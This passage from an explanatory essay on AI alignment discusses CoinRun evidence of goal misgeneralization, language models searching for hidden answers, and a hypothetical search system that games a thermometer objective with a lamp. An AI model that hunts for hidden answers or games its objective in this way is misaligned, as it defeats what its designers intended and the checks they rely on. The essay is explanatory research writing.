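The CoinRun experiments provide all three for a mild case. For large language models, the evidence doesn't yet show whether unwanted behaviour, such as searching for hidden answers, comes from a goal or a habit. Researchers could learn more by training many models with controlled differences in data and reward, then testing them where the explanations predict different actions. Examining how a network computes its outputs would also help, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on every test so far.

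A system can also pursue a harmful aim because its designers gave it one without realising it. Hassabis describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as using a network to guide a search, and the search works towards an objective that people chose. Winning at Go is a safe objective. But if the objective were a thermometer reading, the same design could discover the trick with the lamp, even with a network that correctly predicted the effect of every action.
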